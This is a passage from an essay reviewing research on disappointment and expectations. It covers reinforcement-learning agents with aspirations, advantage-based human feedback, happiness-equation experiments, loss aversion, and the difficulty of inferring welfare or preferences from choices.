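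Dubey and colleagues treat this subjective reward as a rough stand-in for happiness, admit that it is very simple, and warn against generalising to real life. The simulations give a plausible reason why evolution might have made people hard to satisfy. But they don't show that people need to feel disappointed to correct their beliefs, because every program in the study, including the one that learned only from points, updated its estimates using prediction errors. The more successful programs also had the shortfall subtracted from the reward they were seeking, which mostly made them explore. A standard algorithm explored without this subtraction, by giving a bonus to little-tried options. When the ten options were clearly different and did not change, it scored 4,876, more than any program with aspirations, although it did worse after a sudden change.

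### Choosing goals by expected surprise

If prediction errors drive exploration, an agent might also use them to decide what to pursue. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that an agent should choose the goal from which it expects the largest total of future prediction errors. If its estimates stay fixed in the meantime, successive errors cancel out and the total is simply

V − V̂,

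the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of that value. A maze that it has already mastered scores zero, so it moves on to something new. The formula also explains why informed agents score zero, since for them V and V̂ are the same.

An agent that cared only about the difference between value and its estimate, V − V̂, would ignore things it knew to be good. Gershman therefore suggests a mixture, V − (1 − α)V̂, where α runs from 0 (only surprise matters) to 1 (only value matters). When the estimate is perfect, the result is αV, so known goods still count. Apart from a change of scale, this is Kőszegi and Rabin's formula for sure outcomes without loss aversion, and α = 0.5 corresponds to η = 1. The two formulas come from research with different aims, but in both the comparison with expectations is only part of the total.

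Gershman argues that an agent can't easily cheat by deceiving itself. If it made everything rewarding, it would come to expect that and the surprises would stop. If it learned more slowly to keep the surprises coming, it would lose value. The second argument fails in some cases. In Daswani and Leike's example, the agent that has moved collects 2 at every step however slowly it learns, so slow learning would increase its surprises without losing value. The algebra in Gershman's proposal is sound, but the proposal has no simulations or experiments of its own, and whether people choose goals this way remains to be tested. Gershman also says it is not yet a practical algorithm.

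*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025) describes a related theory, in which a person feels good when her errors shrink faster than she expected and bad when they shrink more slowly. Ana could then feel fine about a large mistake that she was quickly correcting.

### People as teachers

The feedback people give a learner also seems to depend on what they expect from it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog avoided it by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

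After every step, people moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (generous praise). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the feedback on the first step of the third round, which was the same for everybody.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
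|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does there. As Gershman notes, the advantage is the prediction error that an action produces on average. The trainer's reference point is the learner's usual behaviour.

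Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The second action has an advantage of +1 for a learner that always takes the first, 0 for one that always takes the second, and −1 for one that always takes the third. A trainer who gives feedback like this can praise a half-right action early on, criticise it later, and stop giving feedback once the learner has got something right.

The dog study fits this model only in part. A dog that was alright and stayed alright should have received about 0, but people clearly punished it. A dog that had been good should have received the harshest feedback, but its mean feedback was slightly milder than the alright dog's, though the difference was not statistically significant. People were probably also judging the detour against the instructions, which asked for the fastest route. Their feedback seems to combine a judgement of quality with a comparison to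 the dog's earlier behaviour.

A learner that treats such feedback as a measure of absolute quality can unlearn good behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small robot running TAMER, an earlier algorithm that estimates the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. They trained it to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total, and to drive forward near a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it one small reward for this, it drove forward.

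To see why, suppose its estimate was 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward, and that it averages the new reward of 1 with the old estimate. The estimate for staying falls to 5.5, so driving forward now looks better. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any positive number makes the action more likely. With other algorithms, the learner may try to collect as much praise as possible. If a trainer praises a dog for returning to the path but forgets to scold it for leaving, the dog can get more praise by stepping off and on again than by walking to the goal.

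The same problem could affect a chatbot. Suppose the quality of its answers improves from 5 to 7 over a year and its users' expectations rise by the same amount. If users rate each answer by how far it exceeds their expectations, the ratings will stay about the same. A developer who read the ratings as absolute quality would wrongly conclude that the answers had not improved.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, give some reason to think the danger is limited. They tested several algorithms on a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward, did well with advantage feedback, although nobody has proved that it always will. Its success makes some sense because V(s) is the same for every action at any one moment, so the best action still has the highest advantage.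 The trouble comes from comparing feedback given at different times. TAMER had difficulty. They also found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores how much less later rewards should count, and they proposed a corrected version that they proved converges.

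## Evidence on whether falling short of expectations hurts

People who see disappointment as a real loss, as a distortion or as a learning signal can agree that Ana feels let down. They disagree about how much the feeling should count, which depends partly on how strong it is, how long it lasts and who has it. Psychologists have studied disappointment by asking people how happy they are just after an outcome. Economists have mostly looked at how people's choices change when they expect more.

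### The happiness equation

*A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known measurements, which come from gambling experiments. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner started with £20 and made 150 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. For example, they could take nothing or gamble on winning 65p or losing 36p. Anyone who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to answer the question "How happy are you at this moment?"

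No prize exceeded £3, but a person's happiness rating typically moved by 17 points out of 100 from one question to the next. The average person finished with £28.51, but the average rating did not change significantly (it was 60 at the beginning and 54 at the end), so the extra money had not made people happier.

Rutledge and colleagues explained the ratings with this equation:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

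The sums run over all choices j up to the present one, t. If the person took the sure amount, CR is that amount. If she gambled, EV is the gamble's expected value, meaning the average of its two outcomes, and RPE is the prediction error, meaning what she won minus EV. The constant w₀ is her baseline, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly past events stop mattering.

Daswani and Leike report fitted weights of 0.52 for sure amounts, 0.35 for expected value and 0.8 for prediction error, measured in standard deviations of a person's own ratings. The effect of each outcome shrank with every later choice by a factor γ, which averaged 0.61, so a win from five choices ago had 8% of the effect of a new one. For the average person, the equation accounted for about 47% of the variation in their ratings.

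Suppose someone takes a gamble that pays £2 or nothing, and she gets nothing. She expected £1, so her happiness changes by 0.35 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.45, where the first term is the effect of the expectation and the second is the effect of falling short of it. If the gamble had been to lose £2 or nothing, the same outcome would have changed her happiness by +0.45.

### What expecting less costs and returns

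Suppose two people are waiting for the same result, and one expects one unit less (presumably one pound, since the laboratory paid in pounds). While they wait, only the expected-value term differs, and the person who expects less is 0.35 less happy. When the result arrives, her prediction error is one unit higher, which adds 0.8, so she is then 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45 happier than the person who expected more.

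More generally, if E is what someone expected and R is what she got, the effect after the outcome is

0.35E + 0.8(R − E) = 0.8R − 0.45E.

An extra unit of expectation therefore lowers happiness by a little over half as much as an extra unit of result raises it. Ana expected an 8 and Ben a 4, so the gap in happiness between them is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, and Ana would need 2.25 more points of result to be as happy as Ben. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, with η = 1 and λ = 2, she needed two more points. The two answers are close partly by coincidence, because those values of η and λ were only illustrative.

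Whether expecting less helps or hurts overall depends on how long a person waits for the outcome. After the outcome, the benefit of having expected less is multiplied by 0.61 with each further choice (0.45, 0.27, 0.17 and so on), for a total of about 1.15. If the loss during the wait stays at 0.35 for each choice's worth of time, a wait of more than about three choices would cancel the whole benefit. This is a rough estimate, because nobody in the experiment waited that long and the effect of anticipation may fade.

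Rutledge and colleagues give an example from air travel. Passengers hear that there is an even chance of a six-hour delay, and then learn that the delay will be one hour. If each hour of delay counts as −1 and the alternative was no delay, a passenger expects −3 and feels −1.05 while she waits for the news. The one-hour delay is then a prediction error of +2, which adds 1.6 and brings her total to +0.55. A passenger who expected to leave on time and hears of the same delay is at −0.8. They add that announcing such extreme possibilities might harm the airline in other ways.

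The design makes it hard to use the equation to separate the effect of expectations from the effect of missing a better prize. In an even gamble, the expected value lies halfway between the two possible outcomes, so a person's prediction error is always half the difference between the outcome she gets and the one she misses. Someone who never formed an expectation, but minded missing the better prize, would give much the same ratings after the outcome.

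### How well the equation holds up

In another version of the task, Rutledge and colleagues showed 21 people the results of only about half their gambles. Choosing a gamble with a good average payoff made people happier even if they never learned how it turned out. When they did learn, their happiness rose with the amount they won and fell with the amount they had expected. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that high expectations increase happiness before an outcome and reduce it afterward.

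The largest version was a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players, who each made 30 choices and rated their happiness 12 times. Rutledge and colleagues divided the players into 92 groups of 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on prediction error was higher than the weight on expected value in all but one. The second comparison is the important one because a person's winnings are the sum of the expected value and the prediction error, so the two weights would be equal if only winnings mattered.

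But including expectations improved the predictions only slightly. Daswani and Leike reanalysed the phone data after removing 762 people whose ratings never changed. The happiness equation's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with a player's ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that used only her winnings. They point out that the average gamble was worth close to nothing, so a player's prediction error was nearly the same as her winnings. The phone game is therefore strong evidence that small wins and losses affect mood, but much weaker evidence that expectations have a separate effect.

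In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the laboratory version in Belgium with 50 people, who started with €5 and left with an average of €10.90. They registered their main analysis in advance. The equation fitted slightly better than in the original experiment, accounting for 54% of the variation. All the weights were again positive, and prediction error (0.15) again had a higher weight than expected value (0.06). A weight of 0.15 means that winning one euro less than the gamble's average lowered happiness by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

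Feelings also lasted longer than in London. The average γ was 0.81, so an outcome still had about 35% of its effect five choices later. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues suggest that this was because people could see their total earnings on the screen most of the time. Still, the effect of a single gamble had mostly faded after ten choices, which took a few minutes.

Rutledge and colleagues had found that their equation described people better than eight alternatives, but this did not replicate. In the Belgian data several models did about equally well, including one that added a term for the gap between what a person got and the best she could have got. The original equation best described 26% of participants, and for another 20% the best model included only what they won, not what they expected. So the average person in these experiments felt shortfalls, but the ratings of a sizeable minority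 can be explained without expectations.

### Does the size of the prize matter?

In these gambles, a bigger surprise always meant more money. Blain and Rutledge (2020) separated the two in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*. They had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. People could see the points on offer for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning from the results. In one task, the better car won 80% of its races throughout, while in the other, the better car changed every 20 races.

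People used both the points and the chances when they chose a car, but their happiness varied mainly with the chances. If someone thinks her car has a 70% chance of winning and it loses, her prediction error about winning is −0.7, whether the prize was 10 points or 50. A model with this error accounted for 50% of the variation in happiness in the steady task and 44% in the changing task. A model in which the error also depended on the size of the prize accounted for 38% and 39%.

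Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness reflects what people need to learn. In their task, the size of one prize gave no information about the next, so it was irrelevant to learning. They expect happiness to follow prize sizes in a task where people have to learn those instead. If they are right, this is the best evidence for the view that disappointment is a learning signal. It is also a problem for using disappointment to measure a loss, because people who missed 50 points were hardly more upset than people who missed 10.

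Another result from the same experiment fits the learning-signal view less well. People updated their beliefs about three times as fast in the changing task, moving 47% of the way towards each new result, compared with 16% in the steady task. Someone who gave a car an 80% chance and saw it lose would lower her estimate to about 42% in the changing task, but only to 67% in the steady one. Yet the weight on prediction error was slightly lower in the changing task, whereas we would expect disappointment to be stronger there if it were simply the signal that changes beliefs. People who learned faster did not have stronger feelings either.

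Blain and Rutledge also found that losing affected happiness more than winning did. Loss aversion could explain this, but so could surprise alone. If a car has an 80% chance of winning, a win exceeds the estimate by 0.2 and a loss falls short of it by 0.8. The loss should therefore lower happiness four times as much as the win raises it, even for someone who weighs good and bad surprises equally. In the changing task, where people won less often, the difference between the effects of wins and losses was smaller.

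The experiments' weights are on different scales, so to compare them we can calculate the happiness a person loses by expecting one more unit as a share of the happiness she gains by getting one more. This share is the difference between the two weights divided by the weight on prediction error. For the car races, one unit is a certain win rather than a certain loss.

| Experiment | People | Weight on expectation | Weight on prediction error | Cost of expecting more, relative to the benefit of getting more |
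|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutledge and colleagues, scanner | 26 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Vanhasbroeck and colleagues | 50 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Blain and Rutledge, steady task | 75 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.44 |
| Blain and Rutledge, changing task | 75 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 0.18 |

Higher expectations did the least harm in the changing task, perhaps because people did not have firm expectations just after the better car had changed. A model that counted only wins and losses did as well there as the one that also included expectations. On these figures, the four-point difference between Ana's and Ben's expectations would matter as much as a difference of about 0.7 to 2.4 points in their results. This assumes that expectations work the same way for a chatbot's answer as for a bet of a few pence, which is a big assumption.

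### Exam grades

The University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) describes a study by William Villano and colleagues. They texted students who were waiting for an exam grade to ask how happy, anxious or sad they felt, and repeated the questions over several hours. The students' feelings depended more on how the grade compared with what they had expected than on the grade itself.

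This is close to a real version of Ana and Ben, since two students get the same mark and the one who hoped for more feels worse. It also suggests that disappointment lasts longer when the outcome matters, because the feelings Villano's team studied changed over hours rather than minutes.

But the students formed their own expectations, and those who expected high marks may have differed in other ways, for example by having worked harder or by needing the mark for a place on another course. A student who needed a 90 and got an 80 may be upset about losing the place as well as about falling short of an expectation. The gambling experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters set the odds, but their stakes are trivial. The two kinds of study make up for some of each other's weaknesses, and together they are strong evidence that falling short of an expectation is unpleasant. None of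 them followed people for weeks, so they don't show whether a single disappointment has any lasting effect on how satisfied people are with their lives.

### Predicted pain and felt pain

Economists measure loss aversion from people's choices, which depend on how people think they will feel. In 2006 Deborah Kermer and colleagues asked people to predict how winning or losing a gamble would affect them, and compared the predictions with how they felt after gambling. People expected a loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but losses hurt less than they had predicted. Kermer and colleagues attributed this to people underestimating how readily they will find reasons not to mind a loss, and overestimating how much they will dwell on it. They concluded that loss aversion is more a feature of people's predictions about their feelings than of the feelings themselves.

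This supports the distortion view of choices, but it only reduces the loss. Suppose Ana's choices imply λ = 2, but a shortfall really hurts only as much as an equal surplus pleases, so the true λ is 1. With η = 1, her utility from the 6 is 4 instead of 2. Ben's is still 8, so the gap shrinks from six points to four.

Mellers et al. (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, argue that earlier researchers mismeasured the pain of losses by assuming that people feel neutral before a gain or loss. In an earlier experiment, Berman and Mellers had asked 151 people to rate their feelings from −5 to +5 and then to imagine an even gamble for $200. The average rating was 1.34 before the gamble, 4.26 after an imagined win and −3.54 after an imagined loss. Measured from zero, the win seems to have the larger effect. Measured from 1.34, the win adds 2.92 and the loss subtracts 4.88, about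 1.7 times as much.

Mellers et al. then varied the starting point. Some people imagined earning $60,000 and others $20,000. Both groups imagined a change of $10,000 up or down.

| Imagined salary | Feeling about it | Fall after losing $10,000 | Rise after gaining $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 1.33 | 3.88 | 1.56 |
| $20,000 | −2.39 | 1.49 | 4.55 |

From the comfortable salary, the loss mattered more than the gain, but from the poor salary, the gain mattered about three times as much as the loss. Mellers et al. found the same pattern with expected exam grades. Most people felt good about expecting a B, and for them getting a C instead would hurt more than an A would please. Most felt bad about expecting a D, and for them a C would please more than an F would hurt.

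The results matter for comparing Ana with Dina, whose life is worth 2 and who expected 1. If pleasant surprises most affect people with low expectations, Dina may be even more satisfied than Kőszegi and Rabin's model implies, because λ in that model is the same at every level of expectation. That would make it harder to treat such feelings as a full measure of welfare.

The size of these effects is uncertain. People in the salary and grade studies were imagining their feelings, and Kermer's results suggest that people overestimate how much losses will hurt. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When Mellers et al. asked a separate group directly whether the gain or the loss would produce the stronger emotion, between 58% and 82% chose the loss, even when the starting point was unpleasant. It therefore seems well established that shortfalls hurt, but not that they generally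 hurt twice as much as surpluses please.

### Do expectations set the reference point?

The experiments on happiness use a gamble's average payoff as the reference point. Economists have studied whether people's behaviour also depends on what they expect, or on what they already have.

In 2011 Johannes Abeler and colleagues tested whether falling short of expectations hurts, using a tedious task. People could work for as long as they liked, knowing that chance would decide whether they got their earnings or a fixed payment. A larger fixed payment made people work longer, although the reward for each piece of work stayed the same. Kőszegi and Rabin's model can explain this. Someone who expects that she may get a large fixed payment will feel a loss if she gets small earnings instead, so she keeps working to reduce the gap.

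In a different test in 2014, Ori Heffetz and John List gave people an object and varied their chance of keeping it. If expectations set the reference point, people with a better chance of keeping the object should be more reluctant to exchange it. Heffetz and List found little sign of this.

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, suspected that such studies disagreed because researchers had assumed that everybody is loss-averse. They estimated each participant's λ and then changed their expectations. People with λ below 1 are gain-seeking, meaning they give surpluses more weight than equal shortfalls. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, they should respond to a change in expectations in the opposite way from loss-averse people.

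Their first experiment had 500 participants, recruited at the University of California, San Diego, who chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. There was a 50% chance that they would earn 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they had done. In one condition, the chance of the $20 was 45% and the chance of nothing was 5%. In the other, these chances were reversed. The model gives the value of doing one more line:

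| Person | $20 likely | $20 unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse (λ = 2) | 14 cents | 6 cents |
| Neutral (λ = 1) | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Gain-seeking (λ = 0.5) | 8 cents | 12 cents |

On average, people were willing to do about 26% more work when the $20 was likely, which agrees with Abeler's result. The effect was larger for people with a higher λ, though the correlation was only 0.18. Gain-seeking people should have done less when the $20 was likely, but they did slightly more.

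The second experiment involved 1,024 people at the University of Bonn. Each had an object, such as a thermos flask or a USB stick, and could exchange it for another. In one condition, people got whichever object they chose. In the other, there was a 50% chance that they would have to exchange theirs whatever they chose. A loss-averse person who can't count on keeping her object should become more willing to exchange it. Overall, the risk of a forced exchange made no difference, and about 38% chose to exchange in each condition.

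This average combines opposite responses. According to the fitted relationship, the risk made people with λ = 1 about 12 percentage points less willing to exchange and people with λ = 2.5 about 21 points more willing. From the average alone, a researcher would have concluded, much as Heffetz and List did, that expectations hardly matter.

This explanation of the earlier disagreement is persuasive, but the model didn't fit exactly: the effect should have changed direction at λ = 1, but in the data it changed at about 1.5. λ and the experimental condition together accounted for only 2% of the variation in who exchanged. Campos-Mercade and colleagues accept that the status quo, attention and other influences probably matter too. The experiments give good evidence that expectations are part of the reference point, but no evidence that they are the only part.

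People outside the laboratory also seem to respond to disappointed expectations. Matthew Backus and colleagues studied bidders on eBay, where someone can be the highest bidder for days and then lose at the end. The longer losing bidders had been in the lead, the more likely they were to stop using the site. All of them ended up without the item, but a bidder in the lead has some reason to expect to win, so the difference looks like an effect of disappointment.

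We would also expect the bidders to behave this way if they were learning. Someone who leads for days and then loses at the last moment may conclude, perhaps correctly, that eBay auctions are a waste of time. Backus and colleagues observed what people did, not how they felt, so their result fits both the view that disappointment is a real loss and the view that it is a learning signal. The experiments with Greek text and exchanged objects also fit both views, because they show that expectations alter choices but not that anybody was unhappy.

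### Who minds most

In both experiments, Campos-Mercade and colleagues classified roughly three quarters of people as loss-averse and one quarter as gain-seeking. The average λ was about 1.65 for the Greek text and 1.49 for the objects, both below the value of 2 in the examples here. They also cite work by Chapman and colleagues, who found gain-seeking much more common in the general population than among students, reaching 59% in one estimate. If that is right, economists who mostly test students have overestimated how common loss aversion is.

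Gain-seeking people can still be disappointed. If Ana's λ is 0.5 and η = 1, her utility from the 6 is 6 − 1 = 5. She would feel nothing only if λ were zero. About 12% of the estimates in the Greek text experiment were at or below zero, but many of these may reflect measurement error. Being gain-seeking does change the effect of uncertainty. The even gamble between an 8 and a 4, which is worth 5 to someone with λ = 2, is worth 6.5 to Ana, because pleasant surprises outweigh disappointments for her on average, even if her expectations are accurate.

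It is doubtful that each person has a single λ. Campos-Mercade and colleagues also estimated λ from choices between lotteries, and these estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with the same people's λ for the Greek text. Someone who hates losing money in a gamble may not mind earning less than she hoped. So we could learn little about how Ana reacts to one kind of shortfall from how she reacts to another.

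Mood disorders may explain some of the differences between people. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied these disorders in five experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the researchers first used questionnaires to separate what the two share from what is specific to each. Participants in four of the experiments then did a gambling task like the one in the scanner.

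People with more of the symptoms specific to depression reacted less to prediction errors. The correlation was −0.14 or stronger in each of the three non-clinical samples, and the same pattern appeared in patients with mood disorders. In the non-clinical samples, people with more of the symptoms specific to anxiety reacted more. This correlation was statistically significant in the three samples combined, but in only one of them alone (0.19). Both effects are small, since a correlation of 0.14 corresponds to about 2% of the variation between people.

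The result for depression is a reason not to take a weak reaction as a sign that someone is doing well. Wang and colleagues also found that people with more depressive symptoms on a standard questionnaire had a lower baseline of happiness in the task. If we judged how well off people were by how little a shortfall upset them, we would rank some of these people above Ana, though they were less happy than she was before the gambling started.

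## Can data separate a felt loss from a misjudgement?

Economists usually infer how well off people are from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If Ana keeps paying to avoid disappointment, they conclude she is better off without it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that such conclusions never follow from choices alone, even if economists could observe unlimited choices and the person never made a mistake.

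### What choices leave open

In their deliberately absurd example, a woman who can have either cake or a painful early death always chooses cake. Suppose she would be happiest if death were her only option, less happy choosing cake when death was also available, and least happy choosing death when cake was also available. Choosing cake is then rational. Asking whether she wants cake removed from the menu doesn't help either, because she can still have it while she is deciding. We rule out such a person by common sense, not by anything she does.

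Let h(x|X) be a person's happiness when she picks x from the set of options X. If she is rational and picks x, h(x|X) is at least as high as h(y|X) for every other y in X. This inequality compares only options within X, so it doesn't show whether she would be happier facing a different set. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that any pattern of choices is consistent with any set of options being the one that makes her happiest.

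Economists fill the gap by assuming that the value of an option does not depend on what else was available. This assumption is often, but not always, harmless. In experiments, most people prefer $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger to $10 each. They may not mind coming out behind. Or they may mind a great deal, and would be happier if somebody else gave both of them $10, but would feel even worse if they chose that option themselves and took $15 from the stranger.

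Expectations create the same gap. Once Ana expects an 8, all her choices compare options for somebody who expects an 8, so we can add any amount that depends only on her expectation to her utility without changing those choices. In the gain–loss model with η = 1 and λ = 2, Ana's utility is 2 and Ben's is 8. If we add 1.5 points for each point they expected, perhaps for the pleasure of looking forward to the result, both utilities become 14. If we add 2 points instead, Ana is better off, with 18 to Ben's 16.

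We can't usefully ask Ana to choose between a 6 that she expects to be an 8 and a 6 that she expects to be a 4, because once we make the offer, she knows she will get a 6. Choices made well in advance are more informative, because she then picks an outcome and an expectation together. But those expectations are accurate, so we can't use the choices to learn how people fare when their expectations are wrong. As noted earlier, pessimism alone could also explain the choices.

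Kőszegi and Rabin find a similar problem with beliefs. Some people would be pleased to hear that a film star had checked into a drug clinic, and others would be sorry. Let h(q) be someone's happiness when she thinks the chance of this is q. By offering to tell her the truth, we can learn whether h(q) is above or below q·h(1) + (1 − q)·h(0), which is her average happiness if she finds out. But we can't learn whether h rises or falls with q. Similarly, if Ana asks for an early hint about her result, we can infer that she dislikes suspense, but not whether high hopes are good for her.

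### Bets that reveal mistakes

We can learn more from choices if we assume something about what people want. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin start from the safe assumption that a person values a dollar equally whether a coin lands heads or tails. Suppose a coin has just come up heads three times, and she can choose between a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails and one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. If the coin is fair, the first bet is worth $2.50 more on average, but she takes the second. After three tails she makes the opposite mistake, and with no earlier flips she takes the better bet. She evidently believes that tails is due after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

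Now suppose the bets pay in fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays 4 apples for heads and 4 oranges for tails to one that pays 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. Because she mistakenly thinks tails is coming, she is really choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples. Knowing her mistake therefore lets us infer that she likes oranges better, even though her choice looks like a preference for less fruit.

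Researchers could measure Ana's expectation by letting her bet on the score that independent judges will give her result. If she bets heavily on an 8 from a source that mostly produces 6s, her expectation is mistaken. Bets can also reveal people's mistakes about themselves. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine offering someone a penny that she can attach to either an apple or candy. If she asks for the penny with the apple and then eats the candy, she has probably mispredicted her own behaviour. Ana could likewise bet on whether a disappointment will put her off using the same source next week.

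This works because beliefs about a coin can be false. Sugden thinks preferences can't be false, so no bet could show that Ana minds a shortfall too much. Even the gambler's bets needn't show a false belief, since she may simply enjoy betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that nobody can refute this from her choices. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because it predicts choices in advance, while the odd taste has to be invented afterwards.

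### Two explanations of the same Ana

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) studies the same problem for machines that infer what people want from what they do. It describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value of each outcome to that person. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The machine observes only the behaviour, p(R).

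Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. If a learner then acts on the wrong reward function, it can do at least half the greatest harm it could do.

They show that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation fails, because the simplest pairs include absurd ones. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts as she does anyway. Another describes someone who wants the opposite of everything she pursues and always makes the worst choices for getting it. A believable account is longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

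We can construct such pairs for Ana, who values an even gamble between an 8 and a 4 at 5 and so prefers a sure 5.5.

| | Disappointment in her reward | Disappointment in her bias |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | A good result, and not to fall short of what she expected | A good result |
| How she chooses | Takes the option with the highest average reward | Marks options down for possible shortfalls that do not really matter to her |
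| Value she puts on the gamble | 5 | 5 |
| What she chooses | The sure 5.5 | The sure 5.5 |
| What is best for her | The sure 5.5 | The gamble, worth 6 |

Both explanations use the same formula and predict the same choices between gambles, so neither more choices of this kind nor a preference for simplicity can decide between them. A learner has no safe default either, because giving Ana the sure 5.5 leaves her half a point worse off if her disappointment is a bias, and giving her the gamble leaves her half a point worse off if it is part of her reward.

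Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking at how a person decides can help. Their example is Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob with a hand that only four tens could beat. She may want to win money and think Bob probably doesn't have them, or she may want to please Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he does. If we could see whether she bases her decision on the cards or on Bob's manner, we would know what she wants, as long as we understood what each step in her reasoning represented.

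People constantly judge each other's motives and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn by observation. For Ana, it might help to assume that a preference is a mistake if she gives it up once she understands her situation. No observation could prove this assumption, but many people would accept it, and it makes the two explanations testable. If Ana learns that her disappointments last a minute and then starts taking the gamble, the table's right-hand column describes her better.

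### Adding what people feel

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, use data on people's feelings as well as their choices. They adapt an example from Kőszegi and Rabin about a woman, Norma, who always splits money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty otherwise. She would love somebody else to take the decision away from her and give her all the money. But if she chooses to hand the decision to someone who would do that, she is responsible and feels just as guilty, so none of her choices can reveal what she wants.

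Bernheim and colleagues had 2,800 people online divide small sums with a partner. In some rounds people chose the split themselves, for example between $2 each and $4 for themselves with nothing for the partner. In others, a computer chose it. People rated seven reactions to each split from 1 to 5: guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. The researchers used people's own choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered to people, then applied these weights to the reactions reported when the computer had chosen.

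On average, a less equal split was worth $1.03 more to people when the computer picked it than when they picked it themselves. For a more equal split, the difference was only $0.37. A planner who copied people's choices would therefore overestimate how much they benefit from equal splits. The weights estimated from one kind of game also predicted choices in another fairly well.

Ana's choices may mislead in the same way. If she turns down a sure 5.5, takes the gamble and gets a 4, she may blame herself as well as feel let down. If somebody else had picked the gamble, she would feel only the disappointment. So we may overestimate from her refusals how much she would mind being given the gamble. Researchers could apply the method to her case by including disappointment among the reactions, estimating its weight from choices, and using that weight for people whose expectations somebody else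 had set.

The weights would still reflect some biases. Bernheim and colleagues can allow for people who mispredict their feelings, because they use the feelings people report afterwards. But if Ana predicts her disappointment correctly and still gives it more weight than it deserves, the method treats the excess as her preference. It also assumes that only feelings matter, so if Ana's book had fewer readers than she expected and she never found out, the shortfall would get no weight.

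Asking people how happy they are would be simpler, but their answers depend on what they take the word to cover. Bernheim and colleagues imagine a man who scores 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher is better for both. If he rates his happiness at 4 and his satisfaction at 5, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness for happiness and half the weight for satisfaction. In their experiment, guilt affected choices even among people with the same happiness and satisfaction scores. Raising guilt from the lowest rating to the highest made people about 13 percentage points less likely to choose an option. A single satisfaction score from Ana would also depend on what she takes the word to cover, and it could miss feelings that affect her choices.

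*From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reviews what such scales can support. Its conclusions are encouraging for results like Ana's, because ratings and choices agree best when little is at stake. When people considered two free snacks, they nearly always said they would choose the one they thought would make them happier. Medical students ranking hospital training posts, however, gave more weight to prestige and their partners' wishes than their predicted happiness implied.

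Timing is a bigger problem. In one experiment that Benjamin and colleagues cite, people assigned to give money to charity were happier at the end of the session than people who received the money themselves, but less happy four weeks later. A rating taken just after Ana gets her result may be an equally poor guide to how she fares over the following month. The order of questions also matters, since people rated their own lives much lower if an interviewer had just asked them about the state of the country.

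### A possible test

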